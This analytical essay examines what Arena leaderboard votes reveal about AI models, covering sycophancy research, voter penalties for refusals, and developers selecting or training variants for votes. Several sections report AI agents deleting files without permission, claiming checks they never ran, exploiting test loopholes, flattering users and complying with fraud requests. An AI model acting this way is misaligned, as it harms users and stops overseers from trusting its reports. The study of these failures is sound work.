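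The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is more detailed. Under it, Claude should attend to what people want from the exchange, the deeper goal behind the request, and the unstated standards an answer should meet. Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and give weight to their long-term wellbeing. Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude that users would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it.

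The 2025 editions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tell models to help users rather than flatter them or always agree. When a request seems to go against the user's best interests, a model should push back politely and then respect the user's decision.

All three documents describe helpfulness in the alignment sense, which can mean displeasing users in the moment. They state intentions and don't show how the models behave. They also leave much undefined. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale object that "helpful, honest and harmless" is underspecified, and that writers on alignment seldom separate values from preferences.

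### Four things a user may want

Suppose a driver types, "Write to the council and say the warden lied about me parking there for an hour. It's my fourth fine this year outside my mum's flat, where I look after her. I can't keep paying these." The driver did park there for an hour, the ticket gives the wrong street name, and the council offers a permit for carers. Four models could each serve a different thing the driver wants.

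| What the answer serves | The answer | How to find out whether it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The literal request | A letter calling the warden a liar | Compare the letter with the prompt |
| The aim behind it | A letter that relies on the wrong street name and doesn't mention the hour | See whether the council cancels the fine |
| What the driver would endorse on reflection | A letter that admits the hour and asks for leniency | Ask the driver again, calm and fully informed |
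| The driver's longer-term interests | Help with applying for the permit, before any letter | Count the fines over the next year |

The third row depends on the assumption that this driver, after a night's sleep, would rather risk losing than win by a trick. Another driver might think it over and still choose the street name. What people endorse on reflection can also conflict with their interests. A person can understand exactly what smoking does, decide to keep smoking, and endorse that decision for the rest of their life, even though smoking is bad for their health.

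A good assistant could combine some of these answers, perhaps by writing an honest letter and adding a line about the permit, but no letter can both accuse the warden and admit the hour. The driver's vote will show which answer they chose, but not which of the four they had in mind.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan studied a similar problem on media platforms in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). Platforms infer what people want from what they do, yet many people regret the time they spend there. In the paper's model, each user has an impulsive side that seeks immediate enjoyment and a reflective side that cares about lasting value. The platform sees only behaviour, which reflects both. Maximising engagement can therefore harm users even when the platform sincerely wants to make them happy, because a change to the content that raises engagement may either improve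 or reduce their wellbeing.

The same reasoning applies to votes. Suppose 60% of voters choose on impulse, and 65% of them pick the flattering model A over model B. The other 40% think it over, and only 40% of them pick A. A's win rate is 0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 40% = 55%, although reflective voters prefer B by three to two. A would lead as long as fewer than 60% of voters thought it over. A developer could raise A's win rate further by making its answers clearer, which would please both groups, or by making them more flattering. The leaderboard would not show which of these the developer had done.

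Voting between two answers takes more thought than scrolling through videos, so impulse may matter less on Arena than on the platforms the model describes. How much impulse matters depends on whether people favour answers that are bad for them.

### Flattery and ratings

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that people reward it. They analysed human comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training and found that agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People also sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

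In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how such answers affect the people who read them. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, participants imagined being in a quarrel in which others had judged them to be in the wrong, and read either a sycophantic reply or a more critical one. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

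| Effect of the sycophantic version | Imagined quarrel | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

Participants nevertheless rated the quality of the sycophantic answers about 9% higher and were about 13% more willing to use the model again. The version published in *Science* in 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reports the same pattern.

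Because Cheng and colleagues assigned the answers at random, the sycophancy caused these differences. But each participant saw only one kind of answer. An Arena visitor who sees a flattering answer beside a frank one might recognise the flattery, or might find the frank answer rude, so the 9% can't be converted into a win rate. The experiments also measured people's intentions, not how their relationships turned out. Some participants with real conflicts may have been right not to apologise.

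Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect on political opinions in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*. In three experiments with 3,285 people, conversations with an agreeable chatbot made participants' views more extreme and more certain. Participants preferred it to a chatbot that disagreed with them, and they considered it unbiased. One-sided facts made people more extreme, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. A model could therefore be warm and still present both sides, so choosing the warmer model isn't always against the user's interests.

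People don't always reward agreement. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), Sun and Wang had 224 people talk to a chatbot that was either friendly or cool and that either did or didn't adopt the user's opinions. Adopting them made the cool chatbot seem more authentic and raised trust in it, but made the friendly one seem less authentic and lowered trust.

Even if voters favor flattery only modestly, this could change the order at the top of a leaderboard. Suppose 5% of prompts invite flattery, perhaps because users ask about their own poem or quarrel, and the flattering model wins 70% of the comparisons on those prompts. If it is level with its rival on all other prompts, its overall win rate is 51%, which corresponds to a lead of about seven rating points. That equals the gap between first and second place in the Text Arena on 22 November 2026.

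### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update had shifted the model towards pleasing users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them towards impulsive actions.

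Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations had generally looked good. In A/B tests, OpenAI had also given the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to check this. It released the new version because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. It also thought that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the sycophancy.

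Each user in an A/B test sees only one version, unlike in a battle, but the test also averages people's immediate reactions. Here the average looked good while the model was encouraging some people to act rashly. Many users' mild enjoyment can outweigh serious harm to a few in such an average, as it can in a win rate.

The episode also gives some support to trusting users' judgement, because people outside OpenAI noticed the problem within days and posted examples of the model praising absurd ideas. Users in general could therefore recognise sycophancy once they had used the model for a while and compared their experiences, which the measurements taken before the release hadn't let them do. OpenAI's account is evidence about the warning signs but not about the size of the harm, because it doesn't measure what happened to anyone who followed the model's advice.

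### Refusals and people who have no vote

When a model refuses a request, the user is immediately worse off, but when it agrees to write a fraudulent email, the harm falls on the recipient, who doesn't vote. The same is true in milder cases. If the council believes the driver's letter, the warden may face a disciplinary hearing over a lie the warden never told. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the friend or partner who never got an apology didn't rate the chatbot.

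In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) used nearly 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons to measure how voters treat refusals. Answers that refused on ethical grounds won much less often than ordinary answers, and less often than answers that cited a technical limitation. The penalty was smaller when the prompt was highly sensitive, such as one about something illegal, and when the model explained its refusal in detail.

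Voters penalize refusals, and some of this penalty is deserved. A model that refuses to discuss parking appeals because they "evade a legal penalty" fails its user without protecting anyone, and the user is well placed to say so. Votes are good evidence of needless refusals but poor evidence of whether a refusal was right, because the voter is the person who wanted the help.

Arena needed a method without votes to test refusals directly. On 3 December 2026 it published a preliminary safety ranking of 15 AI agents with open weights, which anyone can download and run. According to 凤凰网's Chinese report *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), Arena searched 180,000 real conversations and selected 735 requests that a model ought to refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Each model attempted each request five times on a computer cut off from the internet, and other AI models judged whether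 it had helped.

On average, the agents carried out about 15% of the attempts. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small carried out 3.6%, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash carried out 44.2%. Fraud attempts succeeded 18.9% of the time, and cyberattacks 11.6%. The agents complied in 26.9% of the attempts they began by using a tool, but in only 2.1% of those they began with a written reply.

M3.1 Flash helped at least once in five attempts with 68.3% of the requests and refused the rest every time. If each attempt had independently had a 44.2% chance of success, the model would have helped at least once with about 95% of requests. The lower figure means that its behaviour depends heavily on the request. 凤凰网 interprets the results as showing that repeated asking makes a model more likely to help, but nobody argued with the models between attempts.

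These results can't be inferred from a win rate, partly because such requests are rare. The 735 make up 0.4% of the conversations that Arena searched. Suppose battles contain the same share, and every person who makes such a request votes for the model that complies. A model that always refuses would then win 49.8% of its battles against an equally good model that always complies, a deficit of about 1.4 rating points. The true share may be higher, since Arena selected these requests and didn't try to count every harmful one. Even at five times that share, the deficit would be about seven rating points, which a small advantage in style could offset.

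Voters may also care about strangers, but Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that pairwise comparisons don't let people distinguish what they want for themselves from what they think is good for the public. In the PRISM survey, some people asked for guardrails (limits on what a model will do) and others rejected them. A majority vote on one user's prompt doesn't settle what that user owes to others or who should decide.

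### The Arena Alignment Index

In October 2026, Arena introduced an index of how well models act as people intend. Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which people gave agents real work. The index counts failures in the models' behaviour instead of votes. According to UA.News' *Arena raises $200M at a $3.1B valuation*, these failures include taking actions the user hadn't authorised, attributing facts or statements to the wrong source, and falsely claiming to have completed a task. Arena found that models had improved with each generation, but even leading ones sometimes deleted files without permission or reported checks they had never carried out.

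Most users would object to these failures in at least the first two of the four senses. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy a folder has not asked it to delete the only copy of a contract. Counting failures also catches some that users miss, such as when an agent reports a check it never ran. But the index tests only part of claim 6. An agent can stay within its instructions, quote its sources correctly, finish the job and still help someone with a business plan that will cost them their savings. To cover failures of that kind, the index would have to count some advice that users were glad to get.

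If the sessions were spread evenly, each model would have about 3,300. For a failure that occurs in 1% of sessions, each model's margin of error would be about a third of a percentage point. The index could distinguish a model that fails in 1% of sessions from one that fails in 2%, but it would need far more sessions to rank models on rarer and more serious failures.

Models rank differently on the preliminary index of conduct than they do by votes. Several OpenAI models led the index, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. In the Text Arena for 5 to 11 October, Gemini 4 Argon came first with 1,525 points and Claude Opus 5.5 second with 1,507, and no OpenAI model was in the top ten.

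The kind of work may explain some of that reversal. Agents do a lot of programming, and OpenAI's models did better on coding prompts that week. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the highest-scoring models on the index, had 1,545 points on those prompts and Opus 5.5 had 1,550, well within the margin of error. A fairer comparison would measure both conduct and preference in the same sessions, to show how often people approve of work in which the agent exceeded its instructions or lied about a check.

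Other tests of conduct give different results from Arena's index for at least one model. Arena listed xAI's Grok 4.7 among its highest scorers. But iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the safety company Gray Swan found Grok 4.7 exploiting loopholes instead of doing the task in 50.9% of its tests, against 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, runs a similar test called CheatBench, which measures how often agents take shortcuts such as looking up a hidden answer key. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives a cheating rate of 78% for Grok and 11% for Opus 5.5.

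These results may all be accurate. Gray Swan and the Center for AI Safety design tasks with loopholes that let a model cheat, while most of the work people bring to Arena probably has few such loopholes. A model could behave well in ordinary sessions and badly when it has a chance to cheat. The tests with loopholes are more relevant to a buyer whose agents will work unsupervised towards a numerical target.

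A model's popularity doesn't show whether it serves its users' interests well or badly. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked eighth in the Text Arena that week, yet it exploited loopholes in 62.8% of Gray Swan's tests. Opus 5.5, which ranked second, did well on both tests of cheating.

Researchers also disagree about whether conduct can be summed up in one score. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty and non-manipulation. It used AI judges and checked them against human judges. Models that did well on some behaviours tended to do well on others, and a statistical analysis found a general factor behind much of the variation. This gives some support to using a single score, but individual models can still be exceptions, and Grok 4.7 may be one of them.

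### Who should judge a user's interests

Defenders of voting can reply that all these tests replace the user's judgement with somebody else's. The driver knows how much £70 matters, how the council has treated them before and whether a dispute is worth the effort. A laboratory that marks down the driver's chosen answer because it thinks it knows better is, they can say, paternalistic. The founders of Arena have long distrusted experts as final judges, and when LMArena (2026) announced new funding, Angelopoulos argued that measuring the real utility of AI requires giving it to real users.

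The reply is most convincing for the literal request and the aim behind it, because the person who wrote the prompt knows what it was for. It also counts against models that lecture people or withhold information for their own good. Under Anthropic's constitution, such behaviour is a fault, and a voter who rejects a lecture about parking gives useful evidence of it.

The driver is again the right judge of what they would endorse on reflection, but their first vote may come too early. Anyone who believes that people should decide for themselves has good reason to ask them again once they know the facts. Sycophancy makes this more pressing because it deprives people of what they need to decide well. A model that tells the driver the case is weak and then writes the letter anyway still leaves the decision to the driver.

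The argument is weaker for longer-term interests, because people can be mistaken about what will be good for them. The participants who rated flattery highly, for example, couldn't see its effect on them. It may still be right to let the driver refuse the permit and keep getting fined, but the driver's right to make a bad choice isn't evidence that the chosen answer was good. That right also doesn't extend to decisions about the warden's life.

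A model could avoid part of this conflict by giving frank assessments unless the user asks for encouragement only. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that PRISM participants often distinguished what a model should do by default from what it should do on request. Users can't express that preference in a single vote, because they are choosing between two finished answers, not between two policies.

The housing charity could test for reflective preference without overruling its clients. It would show each client two unlabelled answers and record a choice. It would then add a short note from a solicitor on the strength of the case and the permits available, and let the client choose again. Half of the clients, chosen at random, would instead get a note with no new information. If many more clients switched from A to B after the solicitor's note than after the other one, A's original lead would have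 depended on what the clients didn't know.

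## Checking whether developers selected or trained for votes

A developer that knows buyers look at Arena scores can raise its model's score without making the model more correct or more useful. It can test several versions and publish the one that happened to score best, or it can train a model to have features voters like. Collecting new votes removes an advantage that came from luck, but not one that came from training, because new voters tend to like the same features.

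### The best of several variants

Suppose a developer submits ten copies of one model under different names. All ten have a true score of 1,500, but each measured score has a standard error of 10 points, which is roughly what 1,200 decisive votes against evenly matched opponents give. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors too high, or about 1,515. If the developer publishes only that score, it will correspond to a win rate of about 52% against an equally good model, when the true rate is 50%.

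| Identical variants tested | Expected excess of the best, in standard errors | In points, if the standard error is 10 | Apparent win rate against an equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 50.8% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 | 51.7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 52.2% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 52.9% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 53.2% |

A gain of two percentage points in win rate matters little to a user but can move a model several places in the ranking. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026, Arena's top model had a win rate of only 58% against the model in 20th place. That win rate corresponds to a lead of 56 rating points over 19 places, or about three points per place. A model that gained 15 rating points by luck, or about two percentage points of win rate against a close competitor, could therefore rise about five places.

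Real variants differ in their true scores. Suppose the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and the standard error is still 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or 22.4 points, and the highest of the ten should be about 34 points above the average. Chance contributes 100 of the 500 units of variance, so about a fifth of the 34 points is luck, and the other 27 or so are a real lead with voters.

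New votes reduce the part of a score that came from luck. If the lucky copy from the first example receives another 2,400 votes after its release and Arena pools them with the original 1,200, the expected excess falls from 15 points to 5. If Arena counts only the new votes, the expected excess falls to zero.

Hays and colleagues prove that a developer can also improve its chance of first place by submitting copies openly, even if every voter behaves exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. They call this the "lottery ticket" effect. A copy also changes the competition that the other models face, but this effect is small when each pair of models has many votes.

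Their remedy is to make each developer rank its own models before the votes come in. If the votes contradict that order, every model involved gets the lowest of their scores. Suppose a developer ranks copy 1 above copy 2. Copy 1 keeps its score whatever the votes show, and copy 2 is lowered to that score if it did better. The developer's best score is therefore the one copy 1 earned, so the extra copy brings almost no advantage. But this remedy works only on models that enter the public ranking, and the best-known dispute concerns variants that never did.

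### Private testing on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* combined several sources covering two million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of its authors, including Singh, work at Cohere, which builds models and competes on the leaderboard. They say the study grew out of their experience of submitting models.

To find models that developers were testing in secret, "The Leaderboard Illusion" collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. It attributed 27 variants to Meta and 10 to Google. Adding the vision leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. These counts are approximate because models can be wrong about who made them. They also cover only the three months just before Meta released Llama 4, so they don't show that Meta usually tests more variants than its rivals.

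LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the charge of favouritism. It says that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, that the policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that LMArena had tested nine models for Cohere in 2025 alone. But LMArena also promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the old policy hadn't made this clear. Even with that permission, a university group with one model doesn't benefit, because it has nothing to choose from.

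The two sides also disagreed about how much private testing raises a score. Singh and colleagues simulated choosing the best of several variants and at first reported a gain of about 100 points. LMArena objected that the figure depended entirely on how much variation they had assumed. Its own simulation, based on real Arena data, gave about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The calculation in the table gives a similar figure, 14 points.

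In a later version of the paper, simulated battles put the gain from 20 variants at about 50 points, though one of its summaries still gives 100 points from ten. That gain means that the variants' measured scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points. With a standard error of 10 points, about 7 of the 50 points would be luck and 43 would be real differences in popularity. So the two estimates mostly measure different things. LMArena measured luck among identical models, while Singh and colleagues also counted the benefit of finding a variant that voters like more.

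LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that helping a developer find its best variant is part of what a benchmark is for. This is a fair defence of claim 2 (first-sight preference in a stated population), as long as the developer releases the variant that won. LMArena is less convincing when it calls the remaining 11 points of luck minimal, since Gemini 4 Carbon led second place by less than that in November 2026.

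Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to the live site. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, and it is right that the result was not unusual, because chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in four. But such gaps also make selective publication effective, because a developer that can withhold the lower score can get a higher rank by chance.

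### Who gets the battle data

Private testing also gives developers data. Cohere received 5.9% of the prompts when it had one variant on the site and 19.4% when it had three. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google received 20.4% and 19.2% of all battle data over the period they studied, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of battles. The highest share for any model from Reka, a small company, was 3.3%.

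LMArena answered that open models had 40.9% of battles, not the 8.8% that the paper had reported for open-source models. The disagreement is mostly about definitions. The later version of the paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight models, a total of 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also said that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

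Extra battles make a model's score more precise but don't raise it directly. They help a developer mainly by providing a record of what visitors ask. In 197,217 single-turn conversations from Cohere's records, about a fifth of the prompts repeated others. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. These repeats weaken the argument that a live leaderboard is hard to prepare for because its questions are always new, though most of the prompts were still new.

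### What Arena has changed since

Arena has adopted some of the recommendations. Higher-scoring models still appeared more often under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), as last updated in September 2025. By 30 April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) described sampling as typically uniform, with extra battles for new or leading models. The table compares the recommendations with the current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

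| Recommendation | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Arena gives scores for unreleased variants only to the developer |
| Limit the number of variants, perhaps to three at a time | Developers may test several, within the system's capacity |
| Show which models the site has retired | Arena keeps a public list |
| Choose pairs to reduce uncertainty, without favouring large developers | Public models typically have equal chances, with some adjustments |
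| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Arena sets no such quota |

Developers can no longer stop a test of a publicly released model once it has begun, and Arena publishes the result. If a developer tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks its score as "preliminary" until it has enough new votes. In 2025 LMArena planned to require 2,000 new votes, but only when a developer had tested more than ten variants at once. The current rule covers more models but doesn't specify a number. Developers can still test many variants privately and release the most popular one, so the rules address luck better than they address training for votes.

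### When a sign of quality becomes a target

Suppose a model writes letters disputing parking fines. It finds the right regulation in 40% of cases and cites a regulation only in those cases, so every citation is correct. Voters can't check the citations, but they reasonably pick a letter with one over a letter without one 70% of the time.

The developer now trains a new version to win votes, and it learns to cite a regulation in every letter. It still finds the right one in only 40% of cases. In those cases both versions cite a regulation and split the votes evenly. In the other 60%, only the new version does. Its win rate over the old version is

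0.40 × 50% + 0.60 × 70% = 62%

which is a lead of 85 points. Yet it finds the right rule no more often than before, and 60% of its letters now cite a wrong one. Before the training, every citation was correct, and now only 40% are. An analyst who had used old models to show that popular letters were also well researched would be wrong about this one.

When developers train a model for votes, Goodhart's law applies: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Collecting a million more votes would only confirm the 62% win rate. OpenAI had a similar problem when training on users' ratings contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. Choosing between variants by their votes can have the same effect more slowly, since variants of one model probably know much the same things and differ more in how they present them.

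Training for votes can also make a model better. If voters prefer letters that answer every point they raised, a developer can win votes by teaching the model to do that. LMArena's team made this argument in a statement reported by The Decoder, calling it "a positive thing" if testing and data help models suit millions of people's preferences. Suiting those preferences supports claim 2, and also claim 3 (satisfaction) if the preferences last. Whether it supports the claims about correctness, usefulness and users' interests depends on which features the training changed.

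### Training on Arena data

Singh and colleagues tested how much a developer could gain from Arena's data. They trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in whether Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

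| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper reports the rise in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. If the judge's verdicts were votes, the rise would equal about 204 points on the Arena scale. Singh and colleagues think larger developers could gain more, because they have more data and the three versions were barely tuned.

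LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result is not evidence of gains on the live site. ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation was measured across models in general, and a model trained on Arena data might do better with the AI judge than with human voters. The 112% figure is therefore evidence that Arena data helps on prompts like Arena's, but it doesn't estimate how far a model would rise in the live ranking.

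It is also uncertain whether the gain is "overfitting", as the paper calls it. MMLU tests what a model knows, and brief training on conversations would rarely add much knowledge, even if it taught the model to follow instructions better. Separating real improvement from a better match to voters' tastes would require testing the three versions on ordinary tasks with checkable outcomes. The experiment does show that scores on Arena-like prompts can rise sharply without any rise on an independent test.

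If developers all train for the same voters, their models might become alike. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) examines this with a mathematical model in which each developer divides its spending among skills to maximise its win rate minus the cost. Developers with similar abilities can end up with similar products. But in one example with two developers, each is four times as productive as the other at one skill, and invests only in that skill.

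Raman and colleagues found in Arena's data that developers improved most in the categories where they lagged but kept their own strengths. Customers of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, also spread their use more widely over time. Competition for rank doesn't seem to have made models interchangeable. However, the study measured improvement by votes within Arena's categories, so it can't show whether models improved in ways voters don't notice.

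### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case involves both selection and training. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Its announcement, which Willison reproduced, advertised an LMArena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version". According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, that version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. The downloadable model was different, and users soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style they had seen in the battles.

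LMArena released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. In a statement that Willison also reproduced, it said Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then ranked the downloadable version. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that this version finished below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and includes a user's post that put it in 32nd place.

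Luck among 27 equal variants is unlikely to explain a gap of 30 places, so voters probably liked the experimental version much more. In The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel called it "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LMArena". The score was real, and Meta had labelled the version as experimental, but it was a mistake to treat the score as evidence about the model that people could download.

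Style adjustment would not have revealed the problem. The Decoder reports that the experimental version fell only from second place to fifth when the adjustment was switched on. The adjustment introduced in 2024 didn't cover emoji or an enthusiastic tone.

Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* placed the public model 15th of 101 models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an outside measure, at the model's release. The index and the leaderboard cover different models, so this rank isn't directly comparable with the public model's 32nd place on the leaderboard, but neither rank suggests that it was the second-best model in the world.

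### Predicting votes with AutoEval

Developers can now estimate a model's score without new votes. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site launched AutoEval on 30 July 2026 to predict votes with a reward model. Arena trained the reward model on millions of past votes to give any answer a single number, which is higher for answers people prefer. For text, AutoEval works in four steps.

1. It takes real prompts and answers from recent battles.
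2. The new model answers the same prompts.
3. The reward model scores the new answer and the existing one, and converts the difference into a probability that a user would prefer the new one.
4. Arena combines these predicted votes with human votes on other models and calculates an Arena score in the usual way.

The result takes less than an hour, and Arena labels it "AutoEval" until enough people have voted.

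To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to predict the scores of models released later. The predicted and live rankings had a correlation above 0.98. Across more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the higher-scoring of two models over 90% of the time when they were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 apart. When models were less than five points apart, the live votes couldn't separate them either.

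This is strong evidence that AutoEval can stand in for early votes. It also shows that voters' average tastes were stable enough over those months for past votes to predict the ranking of new models. But the reward model was trained on those votes, so it can reproduce the voters' mistakes. If voters couldn't tell which letter gave the right deadline, their votes didn't train the reward model to prefer the correct one.

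The agreement even limits how much better than the votes AutoEval could be. If vote scores have a correlation r with some other quality, a score that has a correlation of 0.98 with the votes must have a correlation with that quality between

0.98r − √((1 − r²)(1 − 0.98²)) and 0.98r + √((1 − r²)(1 − 0.98²))

If r is 0.3 for factual accuracy, AutoEval's correlation with accuracy is between 0.10 and 0.48. The formula applies to ordinary correlations and only roughly to rank correlations, but with either kind, a benchmark that closely matches votes can't be a strong measure of accuracy when votes are only weakly correlated with it.

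Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist models from a large pool before a full live test. New votes on the chosen model would keep lucky predictions from inflating its published score, but developers could still select for popularity much more strongly, because predictions let them compare many more variants. If variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a developer who always identified the best variant would gain 31 points on average when choosing among ten, and 65 when choosing among 1,000. AutoEval could also become less accurate if developers began to select or train models with it, because they might find features that the reward model scores more highly than people would.

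Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that rankings based on the Bradley–Terry model are also vulnerable to deliberate manipulation.

### Signs a reader can check

A buyer can't see how a developer trained its model, but can look for evidence of selection and of training for votes.

- **Is the ranked version the released one?** Compare the full name in the table with the name in the developer's price list or download page, and look for words such as "experimental" or "preliminary". When a model appears on Arena before its public release, the developer must now confirm in writing that the two are identical, and Arena removes the score if they turn out to differ.
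- **Did the developer disclose its variants?** If it tested ten and the standard error was 10 points, luck accounts for about 15 points at most on average, and a lead of 40 is mostly real. If it disclosed nothing, a lead of 10 or 15 points soon after release is weak evidence until new votes arrive.
- **Do the gains appear on measures nobody trained for?** Well-known benchmarks are only a partial answer, because developers can train for those too. Tests that came out after the model did are better, and a buyer's own records are better still.

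The housing charity could keep 100 old cases with known answers and run each new version of a model on them. If a version gains 60 points on Arena and its correct answers rise from 70 to 85, it is also better at the charity's own work. If they rise only from 70 to 72, the extra votes may have come from something other than better answers to cases like these. The charity shouldn't type the cases into Arena, because Arena shares conversations with developers when it tests their unreleased models.
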